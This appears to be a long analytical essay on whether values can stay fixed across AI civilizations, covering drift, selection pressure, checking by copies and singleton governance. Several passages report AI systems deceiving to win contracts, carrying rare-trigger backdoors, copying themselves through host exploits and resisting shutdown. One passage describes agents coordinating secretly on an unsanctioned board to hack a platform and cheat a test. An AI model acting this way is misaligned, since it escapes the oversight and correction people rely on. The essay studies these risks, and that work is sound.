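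Finnveden and colleagues think AI could remove several of the reasons governments have changed in the past. One is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, and Japan, which had almost given up guns, rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Another is that leaders die and their successors have different ideas, but AI systems need not age. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years.

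New technology has also changed values. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This kind of change would stop once there was nothing important left to invent, and a dominant power might survive it even before then. Finally, coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers join them or stand aside, but loyal AI guards would do neither.

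Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds that past rulers could never monitor everything that went on, whereas whoever controls the server running a virtual world can see everything in it and could program it to reset if any key feature changed. But Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to survive advanced technology. Finnveden and colleagues largely set competition aside, because their argument about disruption begins with an institution whose military and economic power nobody can contest.

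Even a dominant institution could find that its aims conflict. Suppose it wants to stay in power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about the risk from hacking, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to attacks that a more divided one would survive.

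Natural disasters worry them less. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because dust could block out the sun for years, but machines could run on nuclear power in the meantime. The remaining disruptions are alien civilizations, running out of usable resources, and a physical event affecting the whole universe, which standard cosmology does not predict. They think aliens are the most likely to upset a stable civilization, though probably not for billions of years.

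They are most confident about a civilization that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could do so without any technological progress. A civilization that lasted longer would eventually have to leave, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or two. Setting aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a civilization could stay stable for a trillion years.

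### Changes that copying does not prevent

Perfect copying does not stop minds from changing as they learn, add abilities or swap parts. For example, a mind might become less generous after installing a better negotiating module, even though every bit of its original goals was intact. Bostrom adds that ordinary growth may bring out a ruthless character that was not visible at the start. He thinks ruling out all such changes might require a completely static society.

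How much learning changes a mind's values depends on where the mind keeps them. Error correction could protect a separate store of goals while the rest of the mind learned, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so almost any learning might alter them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module. He adds that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly, and software "rots" even though it does not age.

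Hanson's examples show that a long life is not enough to keep values fixed. They are weaker evidence against a deliberate effort to preserve them, because no firm or city has ever been able to consult an exact copy of its founders. Finnveden and colleagues would rely heavily on such copies. Most AI workers could return to a well-tested state after each task. If a task needed long experience, supervisors who had seen less of the material could check the work. For an important decision, the institution could wake several fresh copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them debate. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also from Forethought, compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

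A fresh copy knows nothing about what has happened since it was made and must learn some of it before it can judge. Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, suggests regularly restarting a digital dictator to weaken it, because its restored goals would no longer fit the state of the world. So somebody has to brief each fresh copy, and the briefing could mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues would let the copies help decide what the others should be told.

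They also suggest three signs that a well-informed copy has drifted rather than just learned something. It may contradict a value that the original stated clearly. Its conclusions may horrify the original, even when summarized fairly. Or its view may depend on something that it agrees should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. If the institution could not settle such a case, it could choose a safe but imperfect option and keep its AI systems away from the subject in future. That would protect the original values even if they were incoherent, because nobody would discover the incoherence.

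Testing can also miss an AI that behaves well except when it sees one rare signal, such as the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The AI could recognize the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may be unable to find them and so could not include them in a test. Supervisors could watch the AI more closely whenever such an input appeared, or inspect its internal computations for bad intentions. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could build AI transparent enough for such inspection.

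Emulated humans would be harder to keep loyal to fixed values than AI systems designed for that purpose. People care especially about their own lives, so ten copies of a loyal founder would each have a different life to protect and might come into conflict.

### Safety pacts

Bostrom proposes a "safety pact" for minds that want to change themselves. Before installing a new ability, a mind gives agents it trusts the power to reverse the change if they believe it has altered the mind in a way the mind would not have approved of beforehand. An emulation could give a copy of itself the authority to undo the change within a fixed period.

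The copy needs checking as well, because it will learn and drift if it stays awake for centuries. If it sleeps between checks, it stays the same but understands less and less about the mind it is judging. The mind could instead let each version approve the next, so that every checker is nearly up to date, but small changes would then add up. If each successor's commitment to some value were 1% weaker, the commitment would fall to 37% of its original strength after 100 steps and below 1% after 500. A sensible pact would probably use both methods, with the latest version checking the details of each change and the original judging the total effect.

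The length of the interval raises a similar difficulty. Slow changes will go undetected if it is short, but if it is long, the mind has to wait before relying on its new ability, and rivals without a pact will get ahead.

A mind that has become much more capable might also refuse to be restored, or might deceive its overseer. AI researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which proposes AI that places no value on its own survival, points out that existing proposals for corrigibility specify the right behaviour but do not prove that the behaviour will persist when the AI becomes more capable or modifies itself. The paper acknowledges the same gap in its own proposal. A pact therefore works best if the overseer has the practical power to reverse the change without the mind's consent.

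Small risks also add up when AI systems build their successors, as they do over settlers' successive landings. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI will not help it trample on other countries. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each handover had a 99.9% chance of preserving the guarantee, the guarantee would have only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 handovers. The paper warns that this method would suppress people's ability to correct an AI's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for safety, and that somebody could use it to lock in malicious principles.

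Even if a civilization could keep its values fixed, it would still have to decide whether it should, because even a perfect checker could undo an improvement. Bostrom's test is whether the earlier self would have approved of the change. If a slave-owner had signed a pact based on that test and later turned against slavery, his trusted friends might have restored his old opinions. The checker could instead ask whether the earlier self would have approved after hearing the reasons for the change. That would let through more improvements, but also any change that came with a persuasive enough argument. No choice of checker removes this trade-off, because a corrupted mind and an improved one may both sincerely say that they now see more clearly.

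### How rare failure would have to be

Let h be the chance, in any given year, of a failure that a civilization cannot reverse. A change of values that somebody notices and undoes does not count. If h is constant, the chance of lasting T years without such a failure is

e^(−hT)

If the risk of failure is a constant h per year, the odds of lasting T years are even when hT equals ln 2, or about 0.69. Even odds of lasting a million years require an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million, and a 99% chance requires about 1 in 100 million. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters pose a 1 in 10,000 risk per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending its civilization. That is about one in a million per year, which alone would leave only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Their case therefore depends on an AI civilization being much sturdier than ours.

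The target is harder to meet if a failure can start in many places. Suppose a civilization consists of 1,000 independent units, such as settled star systems, and a corrupted unit can spread to the rest, perhaps because it puts all its resources into growth. Each unit then needs a yearly failure rate of about 7 in 10 billion for the same even odds. If its neighbours can contain and repair it, extra units make the civilization safer, just as extra copies protect a file.

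Checking can reduce h a great deal. If r harmful changes happen each year and the checkers miss a fraction u of them, then

h = r × u

Suppose each of the 1,000 units suffers one harmful change a century, so that r, the number of harmful changes a year, is 10. Three independent checkers that each miss 1% of these changes would together miss one in a million. The yearly rate of missed changes, h, would then be 1 in 100,000, and the chance of lasting a million years would be only about 1 in 22,000. A fourth such checker would raise that chance to about 90%.

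These results depend heavily on the checkers being independent. If one harmful change in 10,000 can fool every checker, h is at least 1 in 1,000, and the chance of survival falls to 50% within about 700 years, no matter how many checkers there are. Identical copies are the easiest checkers to make, but they are also the most likely to miss the same harmful changes. An institution might do better with checkers of several different designs, though it would have to be sure that all of them shared its values.

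It would also be hard to know whether h was low enough. To be 95% confident that a type of mind fails fewer than 7 times in 10 million years, testers would need to observe about 4.3 million years of its operation without a single failure. They could do this by running a million copies for a little over four years each. But such a test could not detect drift that takes centuries to appear, or drift caused by events that the testers had not thought to simulate. Experiments on today's AI systems cover far shorter periods.

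The failure rate does not have to be so low at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can probably survive for 10 years uses that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If the chance of failure is 4% in each period, the chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, is almost exactly 50%. The yearly risk in the first decade could then be about 0.4%, nearly 6,000 times the rate in the constant-rate calculation.

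The annual risk would still have to fall to about 6 in 100 million by the seventeenth period, which lasts about 655,000 years. The early decades would also matter far more than the later ones, because an institution whose values had already drifted would use its growing skill to preserve the drifted values.

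## Do today's AI systems drift or change under selection?

People already copy, alter and discard AI systems in great numbers, so researchers can test some of the mechanisms of selection now, though they cannot observe the effects over a million years. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, predicted that the most influential AI systems would end up selfish. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. On this definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless can be selfish even if it has no concept of a human.

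Hendrycks expects companies to loosen their control over AI gradually. They check an AI's work closely at first, stop after months without an error, and later give it open-ended tasks, bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, and a less careful one may tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent might break the law only rarely, but it has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it.

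Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, with which biologists track the average of any trait from one generation to the next:

change in average z = [Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / w̄

Here z is an agent's trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between the copies' trait and the original's. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, while E(w × Δz), an average over all agents, measures changes during copying. Suppose half of all agents refuse to break the law and leave 0.9 copies each, while the others leave 1.1. Selection then cuts the law-abiding share from 50% to 45% in one generation. If one in ten copies of a law-abiding agent is also willing to break the law, the share drops to 40.5% instead.

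The equation holds no matter who decides how many copies an agent leaves. It does not determine whether the covariance is positive or negative, and Hendrycks's critics disagree with him about the sign.

### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, but people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so in many breeds docile dogs have left more descendants. On this view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. If developers, customers and regulators prefer obedient systems, those systems will multiply.

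Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich accept that an army could breed lethal AI in the same way. But they deny that competition must reduce safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy.

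The airline comparison works because everybody can see a crash, but a customer may never learn that an AI-written advertisement was slightly dishonest. Boudry and Friederich themselves point out that AI has far more uses than aircraft do, which makes its failures harder to foresee, and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. Hendrycks anticipated the objection about breeding. He argues that people choose the AI systems that keep them competitive, not the ones they would ideally want, so breeding under competitive pressure is effectively natural selection.

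Their reply also addresses only selfishness and the urge to dominate, but values can erode without either, as in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent AI systems to plan their own evolution instead of undergoing blind selection. A single planner could do that, but many competing planners might each foresee a bad result and still have to keep up with the others.

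AI systems would leave domestication, or "go feral", if they copied themselves without human supervision, passed on differences to their copies, and competed for resources such as computing time and money. Copying alone is not enough, so most computer viruses, which copy themselves without variation, do not adapt unless somebody rewrites them. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of feral competition could produce systems that seek power and resist being switched off.

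In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry describes Tierra, a closed simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites, parasites of parasites and deception all evolved. He contrasts it with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system whose agents rewrite their own code. People still chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents leave descendants.

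Müller and colleagues think AI is closer to going feral than Boudry does. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which AI systems copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but argue that it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also object that farmers breed for traits such as the taste of milk, which leave the farmer in charge, whereas AI developers breed for intelligence, which lets people control other species.

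Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. But they are a weak comparison for an agent with a bank account because, as he and Friederich note in their paper, a chess program has no goal outside the game and no understanding of what it is.

If feral AI systems appeared, attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems hunting the feral ones. A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails, because earlier breeding limits what their descendants become. Feral AI might likewise keep some of the values people bred into it, at least for a while. Rana and Singh want regulators to assess how close an AI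 deployment is to evolving by itself, as well as whether the model inside it is capable or deceptive.

### Agents under competitive pressure

People can also select for traits they do not want. Pilgrim and colleagues set all the rules in the simulated market that charged agents for every token, and accuracy collapsed even though no rule rewarded wrong answers. In eight of ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder out of twenty, which never happened when the experimenters removed agents at random. Prompts that survived to the last rounds contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory".

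Selection pressure was still strong when the experiment stopped. Agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid one unit per token, so at the final average of 160 tokens they were still losing 60 units a round. In the market that fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, an agent broke even at 80% accuracy, which the population had already passed.

Customers who check answers would stop paying for careless work, so the danger is greatest where people can't or don't check. The experiment is also narrow, since selection could change only the instructions and the agents never traded or communicated. Twenty-five rounds under a fixed rule are a poor basis for forecasting centuries, in which people could notice the problem and change the rule.

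El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the models themselves by training them to win approval in simulated sales, elections and social media. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, while disinformation nearly tripled and the promotion of harmful behaviour grew by 16.3%. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

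These are relative increases, so the largest may have started from a small base, and real audiences might punish lies that simulated ones do not. But El and Zou controlled the selection, and when they selected for popularity, dishonesty increased too. Human control of reproduction therefore protects honesty only if the people in control reward it or at least test for it.

Agents can learn to deceive without any change to the underlying model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on how they had done, and rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

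Competition does not always make agents less cooperative. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. The most successful half of each generation survived and advised the new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, agents running a Claude model cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Agents running a GPT-4 model began at around 70% and declined, and those running a Gemini model often fell below 60%.

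All three populations faced the same selection rule, so the differences must come from the models. This supports Millidge's claim that competition can favour cooperation, but counts against any claim that it reliably does. The models are old, and Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the design cannot separate selection from a bias in how newcomers write their strategies. These correspond to the covariance and E(w × Δz) terms of the Price equation, and nobody knows how much each contributed to the change.

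### Drift without rivals

Agents can also change while they work, even without competitors. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal in their instructions and then exposed them to competing goals, or had them pursue another goal first as a means to an end. They measured drift as a departure from the agent's behaviour under neutral conditions. Every agent tended to drift more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and when it came under adversarial pressure, though some kept to their goals much better than others. One cause seems to be that an agent increasingly continues the patterns in its input text as that text grows longer.

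This kind of drift does not change the underlying model. Restarting from a saved state, as Finnveden and colleagues propose for their long-lived institution, would therefore clear it, though briefing the new copy could bring it back. A follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

Changes last longer in agents that modify their own models, memories, tools or working methods. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes how agents that train themselves can become less likely to refuse harmful requests, and how the experience they store can contain unsafe patterns that override their original rules. Wiping the memory would remove those patterns, but also anything useful the agent had learned.

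*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) offers some hypotheses about why agents drift. Developers often add safety training late, as a shallow layer that further training easily wears away. Agents also trust outside material and their own past experience too readily, and repeated self-improvement may strengthen their focus on finishing the task until they neglect the rules. If the shallow layer is the main cause, the problem may lie in how developers build today's systems, and a mind with more deeply built-in values could keep them better. Many of today's agents are also not very safe to begin with. In one benchmark that *Safety in Embodied AI* cites, no agent passed 60% of the safety tests.

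Developers undo some of this drift between releases. Boudry cites an argument that competition has made models better aligned, because pressure to release new models gave companies a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. He adds that laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining the model. Rising scores on alignment tests are evidence of domestication, but only for the faults those tests can detect.

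In July 2026, agents run by the AI developer OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to organise a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Nobody had asked them to coordinate. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200, each in its own closed-off computing environment. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the test they were taking. This is evidence that agents can cooperate without being asked, but not that their values had eroded. It is also a warning for any civilization that relies on many copies to check one another, because copies that can secretly share a trick are no longer independent.

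## Is a single world authority needed to stop the erosion?

Checks among copies protect only the minds that accept them, because a ruthless mind that never agreed to inspection can go on multiplying beside them. In his paper on eudaemonic agents, Bostrom argued that if competition would by default eliminate everything worth having, only a singleton, meaning a single supreme power, could prevent that loss.

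### Preventing ruthless minds or changing what pays

Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. A civilization could stop ruthless variants from arising, or it could change the rules of competition so that eudaemonic agents prosper.

Prevention deals well with copying mistakes. Engineers could encrypt the design of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would wreck it. But this would not prevent the changes that come with learning and growth. Prevention would also come too late to stop people alive now who would happily give up leisure and copy themselves without limit. They would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to bring that about. He would use prevention only as a supplement, for example through a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

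The model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* leads to a similar conclusion. Human control can change the starting shares of different types of AI, but not which type selection favours afterwards. Keeping the fastest-growing type to a tiny starting share only delays its spread, so prevention has to keep that type out completely.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) still recommends a form of prevention by not giving AI agents the power to replicate. If their copies varied, selection would favour the ones best at spreading. The advice is sensible while people control copying, but a single developer could undo it by ignoring it, so somebody would have to enforce it everywhere.

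Laws and customs already help decide who prospers, so Bostrom's second remedy is less strange than it may sound. He rejects the objection that it would prop up the weak, because a society's structure partly defines which types are strong. The remedy also doesn't require every part of the economy to favour eudaemonic agents. Suppose they own 50 of the world's 100 units of wealth, and robots without feelings then expand the total to 1,000. If the eudaemonic agents end up with 200, their share has fallen from a half to a fifth, but they can support four times as many good lives. The concern is agents that would reduce total wealth.

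### Why private spending might not be enough

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would protect eudaemonic agents. One argument for relying on the market is that people who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them. Governments also do not usually tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more, and it is not obvious why they should start.

One problem is that property rights may fail. Powerful, ruthless agents could seize others' property in a coup, take it through a series of small assaults, or press governments for unfair laws. Theft could go both ways, but Bostrom expects the less productive eudaemonic agents to lose more than they gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds the risk of blackmail, which AI could make much easier. A group that cares about many human lives cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so easier blackmail would mostly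 help callous groups. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover unclaimed territory in space, which would go to whoever arrived first.

The owners' values may also change. To keep their share of wealth, eudaemonic agents would have to live forever without changing their minds, or pass on their values undiluted. If some of their descendants lost those values, an equal number of ruthless agents would have to convert. Suppose that 0.1% of eudaemonic wealth passes each year to heirs who do not share the old values, and none comes back. The eudaemonic share would halve in about 690 years, even if both types grew at the same rate.

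Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good, meaning that everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they paid for it. Suppose each dollar spent on a conservation fund for such agents is worth a tenth of a cent to each of a million people. The dollar produces $1,000 of total benefit, but the giver receives only a tenth of a cent. Everyone may therefore spend their money on something else, even though they would all have preferred that everyone contributed.

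The public-good argument applies to people who want good lives to exist in the far future, whoever lives them. People who want such a life for themselves have a strong reason to spend resources on it, even though they fall behind competitors by doing so. The argument about drift helps Bostrom's case least, because a government's values can drift too.

### Taxing one kind of mind to support another

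Bostrom would rather a government tax the outsourcing of mental faculties to specialised modules, and subsidise eudaemonic minds, than ban outsourcing. He thinks a ban would be wasteful, since many jobs would be done most efficiently by outsourcing. Under the tax and subsidy, people would outsource only where it brings the greatest returns.

He gives no figures for the tax, but suppose that ruthless agents' wealth grows by 4% a year, eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 3%, and the two groups start with equal wealth. If the government taxes 0.5% of the ruthless agents' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 3.5% a year, and each group keeps half of the total indefinitely.

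For unequal groups, let d be the gap in growth rates and v the eudaemonic agents' share of all wealth. The rates that stop the share from changing are

tax on ruthless wealth = d × v

subsidy to eudaemonic wealth = d × (1 − v)

All agents then grow at the ruthless agents' original rate minus d × v. A government that acts late needs only a small tax because few eudaemonic agents are left to support, but it preserves only their small remaining share.

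The scheme works only if the tax collectors can tell the two types apart. In the example, a ruthless agent that passed itself off as eudaemonic would avoid the tax, collect the subsidy and grow at 4.5%. That is one percentage point faster than everyone else, the same lead that ruthless agents had before the tax. Selection would then favour ruthless agents that were good at pretending. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. That may be why Bostrom suggests subsidising particular mental architectures, since inspectors could at least examine how a mind is built.

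*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* also supports targeting. In its model, AI systems that share human aims lose ground unless people keep directing benefits to them instead of rewarding all AI systems alike. If people learn to do this only after losing control over which systems run, they can still reverse the trend, but the systems that share their aims have to recover from a smaller share.

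### Why selection returns between rival powers

Now suppose that only one bloc of countries adopts the tax. Its wealth grows by 3.5% a year, while a rival bloc that lets ruthless agents do as they like grows by 4%. The taxed bloc's wealth relative to its rival's halves in about 139 years if growth is continuous, or about 144 if it compounds once a year. The tax stops selection among the bloc's own citizens, but selection continues between blocs. Bostrom concludes that a local power that controlled its own evolution would eventually decline, unless the policies that favoured eudaemonic agents also happened to maximise production.

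The more eudaemonic wealth a bloc protects, the faster it falls behind:

| Eudaemonic share of the bloc's wealth | Tax needed | The bloc's growth | Time for its relative size to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% a year | 3.9% | about 690 years |
| 50% | 0.5% a year | 3.5% | about 139 years |
| 90% | 0.9% a year | 3.1% | about 77 years |

These times would be much shorter in an economy of copied minds. In the middle row, the taxed bloc's relative size halves with every eight doublings of its rival's wealth. At 4% growth, eight doublings take 139 years, but in an economy that doubled every month they would take eight months. Governments might also act before losing much ground. Bostrom points out that a power expecting to lose might cut back its eudaemonic activities at once.

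By this arithmetic, the taxed bloc would shrink relative to its rival, but it would not necessarily be conquered. A small bloc might survive for a very long time if territory were much easier to hold than to seize. The taxed bloc could also postpone the good lives it wanted, as patient agents would, and grow at 4% in the meantime. No bloc can grow by 4% a year forever. Once growth had stopped everywhere, a bloc that spent part of its income on art or leisure would be somewhat weaker than its rival each year, but the difference would no longer compound. Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could stop the erosion is therefore too strong unless all these alternatives fail.

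### What a singleton could look like

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as any world order whose highest power can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify. The machine might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. The boundaries of the category are unclear. Assadi cannot decide, for example, whether the United States was one state or many under the loose confederation of 1781 to 1789.

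The most unusual form is a moral code that enforces itself. Bostrom imagines a code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. If enough agents follow it, and can tell who else does, the remaining agents may find it in their interest to join. Suppose that following the code costs an agent c points of annual growth, while preferential treatment would be worth b points if everyone followed it. When a share q of all agents follow the code, joining pays if

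b × q > c

If b is 5 and c is 1, the code spreads by itself once more than a fifth of agents follow it, and dies out below that. But a cheat that passes as a follower a fraction f of the time gets b × q × f without bearing c, so honesty is the better strategy only if b × q × (1 − f) is greater than c. Even if every agent started out following the code, it would break down if cheats escaped notice more than 80% of the time.

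*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that selection produces cooperation only where agents can recognise and punish cheats in time, and that present ways of deploying AI systematically violate this condition. For example, a program that can return under a new name loses little by getting a bad reputation. But the paper also cites experiments in which AI agents that set prices converged on prices above the competitive level. These agents kept up a common policy with no authority over them, and their customers paid more as a result. The formula for joining also doesn't depend on whether a code is good, so it would work just as well for one that rewarded cruelty.

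Enforcement also takes effort, and an agent could enjoy the code's benefits while leaving others to punish offenders. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies a related problem in a world where AI agents make most decisions about resources and people write only the agents' initial principles, or constitutions. The model reduces each constitution to a few numbers that govern how an agent trades and expands, and selection then acts on those numbers. Some populations start out entirely altruistic, and others consist entirely of enforcers. The aim is to find principles that would keep agents looking after humans even as selection changed them. This approach is closer to what a successor civilization would need than testing one AI at a time.

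A world government would also be difficult to create. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI governance needs far more coordination than arms control achieved, and that states would distrust whoever ran a global authority. It adds that such an authority might do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. Bostrom nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, because human organisation has grown from bands to cities to nations and beyond. Assadi counters that no single state has ever ruled the whole world, but he thinks uneven growth could change that. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15% might allow it to conquer the rest.

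### Binding distant colonies

Laws are hard to enforce across space. If a colony 1,000 light-years away broke the rules, the home government would learn of it 1,000 years later, and its response could not arrive for at least another 1,000. Force might not work even then, because defenders probably have the advantage in space. That advantage would help a rebellious colony resist enforcement, just as it would help a peaceful colony resist conquest.

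Bostrom therefore wants colonizers to be loyal before they leave. The singleton would give every colonizer a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws, and one of those laws would require colonizers to pass this desire on to their successors. The required checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone widespread space settlement until it had mastered the necessary technology.

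Even if each new colony's chance of defecting approaches zero, that may not be enough to prevent defection, because the number of colonies keeps growing. Suppose that the first colony has a 1% chance of defecting, that each colony founds two more, and that better checks halve the chance of defection with each generation. Each generation then has twice as many colonies at half the risk, so its chance of producing a defector stays at about 1%. After 100 generations, the chance that at least one colony has defected is about 63%. If the risk instead fell to a quarter with each generation, the chance that any colony ever defects would stay below about 2%.

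Each colony's risk of defecting must therefore fall faster than the number of colonies grows. This is easiest when colonies are founded by direct voyages, which keep the number of generations small, and hardest when every colony shares a flaw that no check can detect. One defector might do little harm if loyal colonies already occupied everything nearby, but at the edge of settled space it could expand into empty territory ahead of them.

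### Competition inside a singleton

A singleton has no outside rivals, but its members could still compete for wealth, offices and influence. Bostrom accepts that it would have to prevent any internal development that might overturn its constitution, probably by setting separate tax codes for different types of agent and banning the most dangerous types.

His reasons for distrusting markets also apply to the government that collects the tax. In the earlier example, ruthless agents keep half of all wealth, and they could spend some of it lobbying for a lower tax. If they got both the tax and the subsidy cut from 0.5% to 0.4%, they would again grow 0.2 percentage points faster than the eudaemonic agents, whose share would fall from a half to a quarter in about 550 years. Every loss would leave the eudaemonic agents with less money to resist the next cut. Monitoring officials is also a public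 good, so each citizen may leave it to others.

Copies of a single mind might be especially good at this kind of politics. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems, and one might make an unusually loyal civil service. But their internal coordination could also help them override human values, and a group that held enough offices would be hard to remove.

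In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that a world government might decay even if nobody captured it. When outside threats weaken, politicians can focus on internal quarrels and on winning privileges for their friends. He notes that software, legal codes and empires tend to become rigid and fail with age, and that industries innovate much less when very few firms dominate them. But whole biospheres and open industries keep improving, because new organisms and firms replace old ones. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would resemble, and wonders whether keeping it simple, with few interdependent parts, would be enough to protect it.

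The comparison with empires is imperfect, since their rulers died and their neighbours attacked them. A singleton whose only purpose was to protect good lives might also survive a great deal of stagnation. It would still need to recognise ruthless agents and collect the tax from them, even as they kept adapting to avoid it. A commenter on Hanson's post suggests that the central body should deal only with planet-wide threats and guarantees of human rights, and leave almost everything else to smaller units. That would limit the damage when one unit failed. But taxing some kinds of mind to support others requires the authority to know a great deal about every mind, which is hard to reconcile with such a small role.

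Even slow decay matters. Assadi observes that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will support life. He concludes that a world government would make it possible to avoid an unchosen future, but would not guarantee that outcome.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

Bostrom's argument holds only if the default course of competition is disastrous, and he leaves that open. He also warns that creating a singleton might raise the risk of a global and permanent oppressor.

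Bostrom argues that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state because it would have no neighbours. When one state ruins its economy, its rivals may overtake it, some of its people may leave, and it can learn from more successful states. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to make up for the lack of neighbours, though it would have to stop the most ruthless of them from taking over.

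Let q be the probability that unrestrained competition ends badly, and t the probability that a singleton does. If the two bad outcomes are equally bad, a singleton is the better choice only when t is less than q. If a permanent tyranny full of suffering is twice as bad as a world with nobody in it, t must be less than half of q. Bostrom leaves q open, so his paper cannot settle whether anyone should try to build a singleton, which he treats as a separate question.

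A civilization could also wait for better evidence about q, but waiting might make a singleton harder to create. Independent powers could become too strong to persuade, or send out settlers whom nobody could call back. An agreement to delay settling space would keep a singleton possible without creating a government for everything else.

Even a successful singleton might be temporary, because it could meet other civilizations. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could coexist in the universe only if they were too far apart to affect one another. Lukas Finnveden, whom Assadi cites, points out that competition becomes a problem again whenever civilizations from different planets meet.

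If a singleton that had restrained its growth met a civilization that had not, its disadvantage would depend on when they met. If the two had started level and the singleton had grown at 3.5% a year instead of 4% for 1,000 years, it would be about 150 times poorer. If both had long since reached the limits of technology and used all the resources within reach, the singleton would be weaker only by whatever it spent on good lives instead of weapons. Either way, it would again be one of several independent powers and would have to find some way of living with the others.

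## Could many independent AI powers stay stable together?

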